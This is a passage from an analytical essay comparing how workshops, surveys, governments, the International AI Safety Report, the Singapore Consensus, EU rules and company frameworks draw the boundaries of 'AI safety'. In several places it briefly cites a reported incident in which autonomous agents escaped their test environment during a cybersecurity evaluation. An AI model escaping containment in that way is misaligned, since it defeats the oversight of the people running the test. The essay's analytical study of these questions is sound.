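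The audience asked Png who should take part in decisions about safety. Including only current users would leave out communities that do not yet have access to the technology. Png agreed that it was unclear which groups from disempowered countries could be engaged. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed that AI should follow the norms of the community using it, which raises a similar problem because someone still has to decide which part of the community sets the norms.

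Participants also questioned the usual division between near and distant risks. Valenzuela and Harding report that participants had seen people concerned with long-term catastrophe begin to focus on risks that could emerge within five to ten years, because AI was improving so quickly. Participants added that neither the near-term nor the long-term community was uniform in its methods or concerns.

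Speakers and audience members agreed throughout the workshop that the best way to make AI safer is to widen the coalition working on it. This agreement is weak evidence of what AI safety researchers in general think. Stanford HAI had promised in its announcement to gather "some of the leading practitioners of this approach" and "crystallize it", so anyone who thought the field should stay narrowly technical had little reason to come. The objections are more informative because they came from a mostly sympathetic audience.

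*Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, the public summary from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, omits many of those objections. According to the full report, participants doubted that a study run by Google DeepMind could make rules for AI legitimate, and they worried that companies in charge of evaluations would shape them around profit. The summary leaves out both concerns, along with the limits of STPA and the doubts about whether Hadfield-Menell's mathematical argument for inclusion applies to real systems. A short article has to leave something out, but these omissions make the participants seem to agree more than they did.

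Even the full report usually attributes objections to "the audience", so we cannot tell whether safety researchers objected to the FATE researchers' proposals or whether each group mainly criticised its own.

In May 2025, Lazar led a four-day retreat at ANU's coastal campus in Kioloa. According to MINT Lab's *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus*, the retreat's working definition of AI safety was the effort to understand and mitigate severe risks from advanced AI systems, especially systems that operate with significant autonomy from human oversight. The retreat used "sociotechnical" to describe a way of studying these risks that treats AI as part of a system of people, institutions and infrastructure. Participants discussed why even "technical" AI safety needs this approach.

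The definition seems much narrower than Lazar and Nelson's 2023 view that AI safety should protect democracy and social justice. Lazar may have changed his mind, or the retreat may just have needed a manageable topic. The definition leaves "severe" undefined, so serious damage to a country's democracy could still qualify.

None of the 13 organisers of the FAccT session is among the 21 participants MINT Lab names for the Kioloa retreat. The Stanford programme includes three of the FAccT organisers (Ahmed, Rismani and Kasirzadeh) and three of the Kioloa participants (Lazar, Alan Chan and Tegan Maharaj), so it was the main meeting point between the two groups. Yet MINT Lab's website labels both its notice of the FAccT session and the retreat "SAIS", short for sociotechnical AI safety.

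### Measurement and digital safety

In July 2023, CASMI, a safety centre at Northwestern University, gathered 32 scholars from universities, companies and government to discuss how to measure safety. In *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, the centre's account of the event, Abigail Jacobs calls this "fundamentally a measurement problem". A year later she helped organise the FAccT session, whose description rejects the idea that safety is a mathematical problem. The two positions are compatible because Jacobs wants researchers to examine a system's assumptions before they calculate anything.

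Mona Sloane, a sociologist at New York University, gave an example from hiring. Researchers audited two tools that infer job candidates' personalities and found that both could assign the same person different personalities depending on whether the input was a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. An ordinary audit checks whether a tool disadvantages protected groups, so it could approve a tool whose scores are meaningless as long as it treats every group equally.

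Remi Denton of Google described a study in which 56 people with disabilities talked to chatbots. One chatbot, asked for a story about a disabled person completing a task, wrote about a man with no legs who becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs. Participants found this style of story tragic and unrealistic. The story contains no insult, so a filter for offensive language would probably allow it.

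Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* reports that participants in another meeting, the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, discussed the premise that no model is "safe" for everyone. Dobbe similarly argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety requirements only make sense for a particular use.

Eleven researchers from universities, Google and Meta organised a workshop called "What is Safety?" for the 2024 CSCW conference, which is about how people use computers together. In the conference's programme, *Workshops*, they write that their community uses "multiple, sometimes contradictory, definitions" of safety. They worried that this would waste effort spent designing protections for users, and hoped to begin working towards a shared understanding.

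A year later at CSCW, another group used "sociotechnical safety research" for work on privacy and digital security, often with people at particular risk, such as refugees or people abused by their partners. Their workshop also covered the safety of researchers and participants during such studies. At STAIG@CHI'25, a workshop at another human-computer interaction conference, the organisers applied "sociotechnical" to the governance of the most advanced AI. These meetings use the same adjective for different subjects, so together they are not evidence of one growing field.

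Applying four of the descriptions to the healthcare algorithm and the Hugging Face breach gives different results.

| Meeting | Healthcare algorithm | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, 2023 | Included, because cost was a poor measure of illness | Included, because impossible tasks made the test a poor measure of skill |
| Stanford, 2023 | Probably included, since speakers also discussed harms from simple systems | Included, as a harm from advanced AI |
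| FAccT, 2024 | Included, as an actual harm to patients | Included once the agents existed, or perhaps only after the attack |
| Kioloa, 2025 | Probably excluded, as an ordinary prediction model with little autonomy | Included, because autonomous agents escaped their test |

In 2024, an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was hypothetical, and nobody had built the systems it would involve. A funder who followed the FAccT description strictly would have rejected research on preventing such an attack. The Kioloa definition has a different weakness, since a fairly simple model can deny many people medical care.

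### How the AI safety community maintains itself

Workshop descriptions record the stated views of a few organisers. Shazeda Ahmed, who spoke at Stanford and helped to organise the FAccT session, has studied what the AI safety community does. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) treats that community as having its own terminology, source texts and claims to knowledge. It traces the community's ideas to the study of existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It also examines four things that spread those ideas: online communities and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

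Valenzuela and Harding's account of Ahmed's Stanford talk describes how the AI safety field publishes work, recruits researchers and gets funding. The Alignment Forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, so it serves as a substitute for a journal. Forecasts help recruit researchers, especially when AI improves faster than forecasters expected. Much of the research comes from AI companies and from non-profits that effective altruists fund. Prizes attract people from the wider AI community, but Ahmed thought they mattered less than the other factors.

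A moderator's decision to reject a contributor is better evidence than a mission statement of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the operative concept, because the moderator is applying a definition. But Ahmed and colleagues looked at places where the AI safety community gathers, so they were likely to find a cohesive community. They chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. To show that AI safety is unusually closed, someone would have to study FATE researchers in the same way, since they also have their own conferences and standard texts.

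Kroll and colleagues use the paper more forcefully. As part of their case for rejecting questions of risk "from AI", they quote its claim that the AI safety community has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and does not engage with outside work. Ahmed's discussion at Stanford was more balanced, and she suggested that FATE researchers could learn from how the community builds a field.

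The paper analyses institutions rather than surveying their members' beliefs. In a separate project, Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied the working practices of alignment researchers. At Stanford, she reported that these researchers had no consensus on how to measure progress, which suggests more disagreement than the shared forums and texts imply.

Interviewers can also set the boundary of AI safety through the questions they choose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. Interviewers asked people to imagine a future without a catastrophe and explain what "we" had done to prevent it. They also asked which research would reduce existential risk the most. Someone who studies bias in a benefits system would find these questions hard to answer. The interviews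 can show where people who worry about catastrophe disagree, but not how many researchers define AI safety as preventing catastrophe.

### A survey of 93 experts

Bo and colleagues surveyed a wider range of people in 2026. Their main subject was research with human participants, but they also asked experts from different fields to rate the same risks. They received 93 usable responses and interviewed 17 of the respondents.

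Bo and colleagues let anyone who identified as working on AI safety or ethics take part, partly to include people who feel excluded by narrower definitions of AI safety. Of the 93 participants, 32 gave their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as philosophy or ethical theory. "Sociotechnical" here means disciplines such as psychology, human-computer interaction and social science.

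Most respondents (77) identified with more than one area, which supports the view that the camps overlap. However, the 77 could include technical researchers who also work on policy but have no connection to AI ethics.

Respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that each of four risks had already materialised. For each risk, they also rated how useful four methods would be for understanding and addressing it. The table gives two of the four methods for each risk.

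| Risk | Already materialised (average) | A method involving people | A method without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring | 3.07 | Test whether making the AI more transparent makes judges fairer | Train the AI under mathematical fairness rules |
| Loss of programming skills | 2.66 | Track employees' performance over time | Benchmark how far the AI takes decisions away from users |
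| Loss of linguistic diversity | 1.94 | See how people use an AI that answers in their local language | Train the AI to represent more languages |
| Loss of control or human extinction | 1.26 | Interview teams that have deployed powerful systems | Study the model's internal mechanisms |

Bo and colleagues call the first rating "imminence", but someone who expects a catastrophe next year would still have to answer that it has not happened. The low figure for extinction therefore does not mean experts think extinction is far away.

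The ratings of overall risk, which combine likelihood and severity, are more relevant to the dispute over scope. Respondents rated biased decisions and extinction as riskier than the other two (an average of 2.97 against 2.27). The ratings did not differ detectably between disciplines, though they should have if technical researchers cared only about extinction and social scientists only about bias. This result fits the claim in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* that groups which disagree about priorities still want many of the same outcomes.

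But the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference, because the three main groups had only about 25 to 30 people each. The extinction scenario also described humanity losing control over technology and resources, so a respondent could rate it as serious while doubting that AI will kill everyone.

Disciplines differed more clearly over evidence. In the survey's reference case, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Among technical researchers, this preference was 0.32 points weaker, at about 0.42 points. The preference was also 0.33 points weaker for future risks. If the two effects are additive, technical researchers favoured methods involving people by only about 0.09 points when considering extinction.

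The methods offered to respondents may explain part of that result. For extinction, the options involving people were expert testing and interviews with teams that had deployed powerful systems. Neither measures how AI affects the public, so respondents who wanted that kind of evidence could not choose it.

### What the interviews add

Several technical researchers told Bo and colleagues that their own field's methods were too narrow. One said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", which they had assumed in their work that somebody else had already done. This assumption is much the same as the mistake Selbst and colleagues call the formalism trap.

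Another technical researcher described people in AI safety as trying to get ahead of harms that have not yet happened, and wanted a set of indicators for when technology starts to disempower people. Concern about disempowerment is typical of work on long-term risk, but developing the indicators would require studying people's lives.

The interviews suggest another reason why few published studies involve people. One researcher put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another had fully planned a study of people working with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. In the survey, lack of time was the biggest barrier to human research, followed by lack of funding. Counting publications can therefore understate researchers' interest in studying people. In every discipline, respondents rated human research as more valuable than their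 current practice would suggest.

One student, whose supervisor mainly wanted to improve benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. Classifying that student's papers by title would probably misrepresent the student's interests. But such pressure may be unusual, since respondents rated career concerns only 0.93 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time.

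Bo and colleagues did most of their recruiting at the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, whose attendees were willing to come to an event named for both safety and ethics. But one interviewee felt that the conference still reflected safety more than ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another said that attempts to connect the two communities had not quite worked that year.

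The interviewees had also volunteered to discuss human research, and most had done it or similar work. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably lacks sceptics, and argue that the divide over methods is therefore larger than they measured. This is plausible for technical researchers who see no value in human studies.

The survey probably also missed people who reject the term "AI safety", or who think discussing extinction distracts from present harm. They might have rated the extinction scenario very low risk, so the apparent agreement about risks may not extend to them. Only seven respondents worked in industry, although companies employ many of the people who decide which tests a model must pass before release.

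Neither *Big Picture AI Safety* nor Bo and colleagues asked respondents which harms belong to AI safety. Researchers could give the same list of cases to technical safety researchers, FAccT attendees and safety engineers. They could ask each person to define AI safety, and then to say which cases they would accept studies of in an AI safety journal or support from an AI safety fund. Someone who defines the field as covering all harms from AI but declines to fund a study of the healthcare algorithm would be an example of the gap that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. The researchers would also need to recruit from several conferences and follow up with people who did not reply, since those people may draw the boundary differently.

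## Government, company and funder documents

Institutions rarely answer surveys about what counts as AI safety, but many publish documents that say what their safety work covers. A government that founds a safety institute has to describe the institute's job, and a company that promises to test for dangerous capabilities has to list them. These documents are good evidence of what an institution has promised to work on, since outsiders can hold it to the wording, but much weaker evidence of what its staff do.

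### "Sociotechnical" in official documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, quote its statement that AI systems are "inherently socio-technical in nature". They also quote the UK government, which called for "the sociotechnical infrastructure needed to understand the risks of advanced AI" when it introduced its AI Safety Institute in January 2024.

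NIST's sentence covers every AI system and implies that nobody can assess one by looking at the software alone. The British phrase describes something to be built, and "infrastructure" could mean anything from a testing laboratory to an advisory board. Chen and Metcalf complain that officials often leave "sociotechnical" undefined, and that some technologists use it to dismiss problems they think engineers shouldn't have to deal with. Chen and Metcalf think the word should widen responsibility, so that a developer still answers for a product after releasing it, but a government can call AI sociotechnical without accepting that.

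Describing AI systems as socio-technical also does little to stop an agency from removing references to a particular harm from its framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. NIST could make all of these deletions without changing the sentence about socio-technical systems.

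### Two institutes with new names

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by independent experts and published by the UK government, credits the "AI Safety Institute" for its secretariat in the January 2025 edition and uses the institute's new name, the "UK AI Security Institute", in the February 2026 edition.

The government announced the change in February 2025, saying that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement is unusually informative because official documents rarely list exclusions. It also shows that severity was not the only test, since fraud against one pensioner falls within the remit while a biased model that keeps thousands of patients from treatment seems to fall outside it.

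The exclusion of bias is consistent with Krueger's suspicion that the move from "safety" to "security" was partly a reaction to "wokeness", but the announcement does not give this as a reason.

The statement about focus did not rule out work on other topics, however. Staff of the renamed institute helped run the secretariat for the 2026 edition, which covers job losses and the loneliness of some people who use AI companions, neither of which is a security risk in the ordinary sense.

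In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By contrast, the national advisory committee had asked the institute to take an expansive view of safety.

NIST describes all AI systems as socio-technical, and it also runs the American centre, which concentrates on a few dangerous capabilities. These positions are compatible, just as a fire service can accept that poor housing causes fires without taking charge of housing policy. But the centre's narrow focus makes sense only if another office handles the risks it leaves out, and renaming an office doesn't create another one to do that work.

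In October 2024, before it was renamed, the UK institute opened a programme of Systemic Safety Grants with the national research funding agency. The first round offered £4 million for about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each. "Systemic" referred to the services and infrastructure where people deploy AI, such as hospitals and banks, so a study of how nurses respond to an alarm could plausibly qualify.

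That makes the programme one of the clearer official commitments to sociotechnical research, but it was small. The whole round came to roughly $5 million, and the largest grant was worth about $260,000 at the time, less than the $300,000 that one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees needed for a single study of people working with AI. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion for 2024 and describe known spending on society's resilience to AI as small by comparison.

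### What the International AI Safety Report added and dropped

World leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The report is the closest document to an official list of AI risks. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) covered 13 risks in three groups. The 2026 edition keeps the groups but covers eight risks.

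| Group | In both editions | Only in 2025 | Only in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harmful fake content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | None | None |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control | Bias | None |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs | Global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Human autonomy |

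The 2026 edition kept all the risks from malicious use. Of the six risks it dropped, five were systemic and the other was bias. A footnote acknowledges the narrower scope and lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what is left out. It does not mention the research divide or market concentration, but Bengio and colleagues still cover part of the latter elsewhere. They now treat reliance on a few models as a difficulty for governments, because one fault could spread through healthcare, finance and education at once.

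The new entry, human autonomy, concerns people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It includes evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and that people trust automated answers without checking them. Researchers can find these harms only by studying users, so the shorter list isn't simply more technical.

Bengio and colleagues say they focused on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because scientific understanding is most limited there. They also wanted to complement the work of other bodies that consider wider effects, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations.

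The first reason does not explain the choices very well. In 2025, Bengio listed several harms that were already well established, including scams, sexual images made without consent, unreliable answers, biased outputs and privacy violations. Dropping established harms would have removed all five, but the new edition kept the first three and dropped bias and privacy. Research on bias was also unfinished, since the 2025 edition reported that researchers had just found subtler forms of it.

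Dividing the work with the United Nations is a better explanation, and it is reasonable because two panels need not review the same studies. But a reader who knows only the title could easily assume that AI safety consists of just eight risks. Bengio and colleagues partly guard against this by noting that the governments at Bletchley also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

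The list is also weaker evidence of governments' views than the number of countries involved suggests. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the content, and, according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any government's views. The list shows what a large group of experts, after consultation, considered suitable for a publication about AI safety.

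### Dobbe's objection

Roel Dobbe published *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* on 5 February 2025, a week after the first edition. He sees safety as a property of whole systems, not of models, and he also had several complaints about that edition in particular.

The report concluded that the best technical methods for managing risk had "highly significant limitations", and that nobody could offer the numerical guarantees common in other safety-critical industries. One of Dobbe's criticisms was that these findings should have made its writers question their approach. The report mentioned system safety at the start of the chapter on managing risk, but not in the executive summary, which is the part busy officials are most likely to read.

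He also objected that the writers did not explain how they had chosen the risks on their list or say whether it was complete. A list with no stated method is hard to challenge, because a critic cannot tell whether the writers rejected a missing risk or never thought of it.

Dobbe's deeper worry is what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". A bridge design is limited by the strength of steel, but software has no such physical limit, so people keep adding functions and patching the problems that follow. Eventually nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe considers general-purpose AI the extreme case. In his view, adding filters to a finished model is another patch, and a company that "mitigates" a risk has already accepted that some of it will remain.

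Accepting some risk is normal, though, as when airlines fly in bad weather or hospitals perform surgery. Dobbe himself acknowledges that a well-designed system can cope with unreliable parts. The curse of flexibility is a good reason to keep these models out of some safety-critical jobs, but it doesn't show that filters are a waste of effort where people already use the models.

Bengio said that the 2025 edition evaluated technical methods, recommended no policies and did not try to assess every effect on society. It is therefore unfair to criticise the survey just for being technical. Dobbe's complaint is stronger because the survey's responses did not match the risks it listed. Six of its 13 risks were systemic, including the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, but the chapter on responses was called "Technical approaches to risk management". Better training methods or monitoring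 tools would do very little to narrow the research gap.

The 2026 edition reduces this mismatch by covering fewer systemic risks and a wider range of causes and responses. Its chapter on responses is now called just "Risk management". Bengio and colleagues describe how competition can push companies to put speed before safety, and how firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They discuss protection for whistleblowers, who inside a company should be responsible for a risk, and how society can recover when safeguards fail. They also include STPA among the methods for analysing risk. Their approach is roughly that of someone who accepts Critch's argument about methods but not Lazar and Nelson's about harms.

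Their glossary also changed its definition of safety. In 2025 safety meant avoiding harmful outputs, and it now means that an AI system is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This moves the emphasis from what a model produces to what happens afterwards, as Dobbe wanted. But the definition covers only two of the three groups of risk, leaving out systemic risks even though they appear in a safety report. A "system" is still defined as a model with components such as a chat interface, which excludes the person using it.

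These changes address several of Dobbe's points, though he may or may not have caused them. He is an informal reviewer of the new edition, and one of its core writers, Rismani, developed the hazard analysis of the sepsis alarm with him. But the first edition's team also included critics of narrow technical work, among them Deborah Raji, another of Dobbe's co-authors. Including such critics evidently does not determine what the final text covers.

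### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with researchers from leading Chinese universities. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), covers only "technical AI safety research" and excludes research on policy. It describes technical solutions as "necessary but not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI.

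This position is more careful than the one critics usually attack, because it restricts a research agenda without claiming that the agenda is enough. It may also explain how so many rivals could sign up. Song and colleagues look for "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that a company or country would gladly share because it gives competitors little advantage. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety standards. Cooperating on policy is much harder, because a rule that slows one country's companies may help another's.

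The comparison with Boeing also suggests that such an agreement leaves out business pressure. Boeing had access to its industry's shared knowledge when it built the 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure largely to business pressure, which a technical standard would not have removed.

Song and colleagues use "technical" broadly. They sort research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Assessment includes field tests of effects on labour, misinformation and privacy, and control includes research into how economic and security institutions can adapt. A sociologist could do much of this work, so the exclusion seems to concern what governments should do more than which methods researchers should use.

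A diagram in the document shows that the same safeguard can be classified differently depending on where the system boundary is drawn. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of development if the system includes the filter, and part of control if the system is only the language model. The caption seems to mix up the area numbers, but the point is clear enough.

A committee of eight, several of them closely involved in work on advanced AI, wrote the first draft, and the participants then commented on it. The "consensus" in the final text is therefore limited to what the participants could agree on within the scope the committee had proposed. Song and colleagues say that their definitions are no better than anyone else's. But they explain "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", which makes reliability part of safety again, a few months after Dobbe had argued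 for keeping the two apart.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" appears in most of these documents, but its meanings hardly overlap. The difference matters because the term triggers legal duties in European law.

The introduction to the 2026 edition defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of very capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The glossary defines them as risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". A risk can fit the second definition but not the first. If one hospital relied on an AI system and stopped training its staff to diagnose patients, an organisation would have changed without any widespread deployment.

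Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a systemic risk must be linked to a model's capabilities, a link that the glossary rules out. The Act defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the European market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it.

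Evaluation research uses "systemic" in a third sense. The outermost layer of testing in Weidinger and colleagues' framework is systemic impact, which covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. The table shows how each meaning applies to four cases.

| Case | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | EU AI Act | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model helps a novice make a biological weapon | No, this is malicious use | Yes | Mainly a matter for the two inner layers |
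| Companies hire fewer young writers because they use chatbots | Yes | Only if the effect is large and comes from the most capable models | Yes |
| One faulty model disrupts many banks and hospitals | Yes by the introduction, less clearly by the glossary | Yes, if the model is capable enough | Yes |
| Hospitals use healthcare costs to judge how ill patients are | No, the model is not general-purpose | No, for the same reason | No, the model is not generative |

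The healthcare algorithm in the last row harmed patients through a pattern in a whole country's medical spending, which is close to what most people would mean by "systemic". Yet it fails all three tests, because each applies only to a particular kind of AI. A minister who hears that a company has assessed "systemic risk" therefore has to ask which list it used.

### The European list of compulsory risks

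The Act's definition is broad, so the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies know which risks to examine. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with mandatory duties.

The Code specifies four systemic risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider wider types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. For these, the company first decides whether its model poses a systemic risk, and must do the full assessment only if it decides that it does.

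Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the compulsory risks, but a March 2025 draft moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Digital rights groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. They argued that protecting fundamental rights had become voluntary, although the Act names those rights in its definition of systemic risk.

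Dobbe had raised related concerns before that draft appeared, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He reported a common criticism that the Act's risk-based approach gives human rights too little protection, because what regulators can enforce depends on product safety standards. He also cited a campaign group's research, which found that the technology industry dominates the bodies that write those standards. He himself argued that a single certificate for a general-purpose model would suit large companies well but could not establish that the model was safe in a school or a benefits office.

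There is a fair case for the short list. A company that has to assess every possible risk may not assess any of them properly, and four named risks are concrete enough for a regulator to check. The legal definition also supports a short list, because it covers only risks specific to the most capable models. Only a very capable model is likely to help someone build a weapon, but simple software can discriminate, as the healthcare algorithm did. The Act also deals with bias elsewhere, through separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. In some cases, these rules require an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

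That last argument works better for a hiring tool than for a chatbot. If a leading model describes women's careers less ambitiously than men's, the bias can reach hundreds of millions of people through ordinary conversations that no high-risk rule covers. Under the Act, a model's reach is a reason to call a risk systemic, so this bias could qualify. Under the Code, the company that built the model would be the first to decide whether it does.

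### Persuasion in company frameworks

Companies also write their own lists of risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. These frameworks describe what a developer will do if its models reach certain levels of capability. They cover different risks, and persuasion is a useful test because its harm depends so heavily on people and institutions. The versions in force in 2025 treated persuasion in three ways.

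OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four risk categories. The April 2025 revision removed it and tracks only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, such as its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

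Anthropic had not included persuasion in its policy in the first place. It acknowledged there that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered the capability too poorly understood as yet to make commitments about it. By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result.

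OpenAI's criteria explain part of the difference. The company tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if it would be sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many sociotechnical harms would fail the last criterion because they build up slowly and people can in principle reverse them. A company could apply these rules honestly and still not track the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear until it was too late to undo.

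The persuasion experiments give each company some support. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human persuaders, little of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months, so the harm from one conversation may well be reversible. But that follow-up does not show how much remained after a week or a month, and a temporary change of mind just before an election can have a lasting result. A criterion based only on the effect on the voter would miss this.

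A company may also have agreed to more than its own framework states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the European Code, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation in their most capable models even if their own documents leave it out. Readers need both sources, because OpenAI's framework alone suggests that the company has stopped treating persuasion as a serious risk, and the Code does not show how the three companies differ in their treatment of it.

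Even a risk on every list may get little attention in practice. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well companies' risk management works, partly because few companies report incidents in a way that would let outsiders check. Cybersecurity was one of the three categories OpenAI had promised to track, yet in the Hugging Face breach, the agents escaped during a test of that capability, and staff who had seen an alert let the test continue.

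## Inventories of responses: what counts as a safety measure

Company and government frameworks mostly list dangers. Other researchers have listed responses to these dangers, and they also had to decide what belongs to AI safety.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2024) came from conversations, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, among researchers who wanted the AI safety and AI ethics communities to work together more. The group of 14 included Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who wants AI safety to cover research on every harm from AI, and David Krueger, who has described drawbacks of broadening the term. The group still agreed on 15 research proposals.

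| Group | Proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Effective AI governance | 7 | Design liability rules; find out what support whistleblowers need |
| Understanding AI systems | 5 | Study accidents in their social setting; evaluate the models that score a chatbot's answers during training |
| Improving AI's social impacts | 3 | Track the effects of AI in social media; build tools that reduce polarisation |

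The group left out ideas that had little support, that nobody was available to discuss in depth, or that called for action, such as founding a public body or reorganising a company, instead of new research. This is a reasonable rule for a research agenda, and it does not imply that a new regulator would fail to make AI safer. But a funder who treated the agenda as a full list of AI safety work would pay for a study of what whistleblowers need and turn down a group that gives them legal help.

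The rule was also hard to follow. The proposal on liability includes implementing policies through advocacy campaigns and "judicial activism", and the one on public deliberation calls for giving deliberative processes real power over decisions about AI. Neither activity is research in the ordinary sense. Research on liability is meant to change the law, so it is hard to say where the research stops.

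### Two larger inventories

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", so a response does not have to be research to count. The paper collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including the first *International AI Safety Report* and a draft of the European Code of Practice.

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
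|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% | None |

Only nine of the 831 measures concern model alignment. Most of the measures in these documents are about what organisations do, which counts against the idea that official lists treat safety as purely technical. But the totals depend on how finely each document divides its advice. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45 percent. If a standards body splits record-keeping into 20 duties, it adds 20 items, while a training method that took years to develop may add only one. Saeri and colleagues warn that a frequent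 measure is not necessarily important or widely adopted.

"Safety culture" was among the items they could not classify, because it does not easily translate into a discrete action. A list of actions therefore leaves out something that Kroll and colleagues consider one of the main influences on whether accidents happen.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, studied how people responded to AI incidents. They used an AI model to extract responses from 6,893 news articles and sort them into Saeri and colleagues' categories. Many responses did not fit, so they added four categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal action, financial and market measures, and denial of responsibility. They also added two subcategories to the existing categories. The new subcategories account for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40 percent.

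The two inventories differ partly because of their sources. One draws on frameworks, which describe what a careful developer should do. The other draws on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a lawsuit than about a retrained model. The methods also differ. Saeri and colleagues had people extract the mitigations after finding that language models sometimes invented, merged or missed them. Popchanovska and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify texts and checked a sample of 300 by hand.

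*When AI Fails, What Works?* counts responses to AI failures but does not measure whether they worked. The responses it counts for disturbing videos on YouTube Kids include an apology as well as the removal of more than 50 channels. Saeri and colleagues did not test effectiveness either, so their 831 "mitigations" are actions that somebody expects to reduce a risk. A company's denial clearly does not meet their definition, because its purpose is to limit the company's liability.

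### Training and filters

Minors' emotional dependence on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, is a case that involves nearly every kind of response. A survey by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried one and 52 percent used them at least a few times a month, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. The law firm ZwillGen describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots fostered dependency, facilitated suicide or put engagement before safety. These are allegations, and the survey measured use, not dependence.

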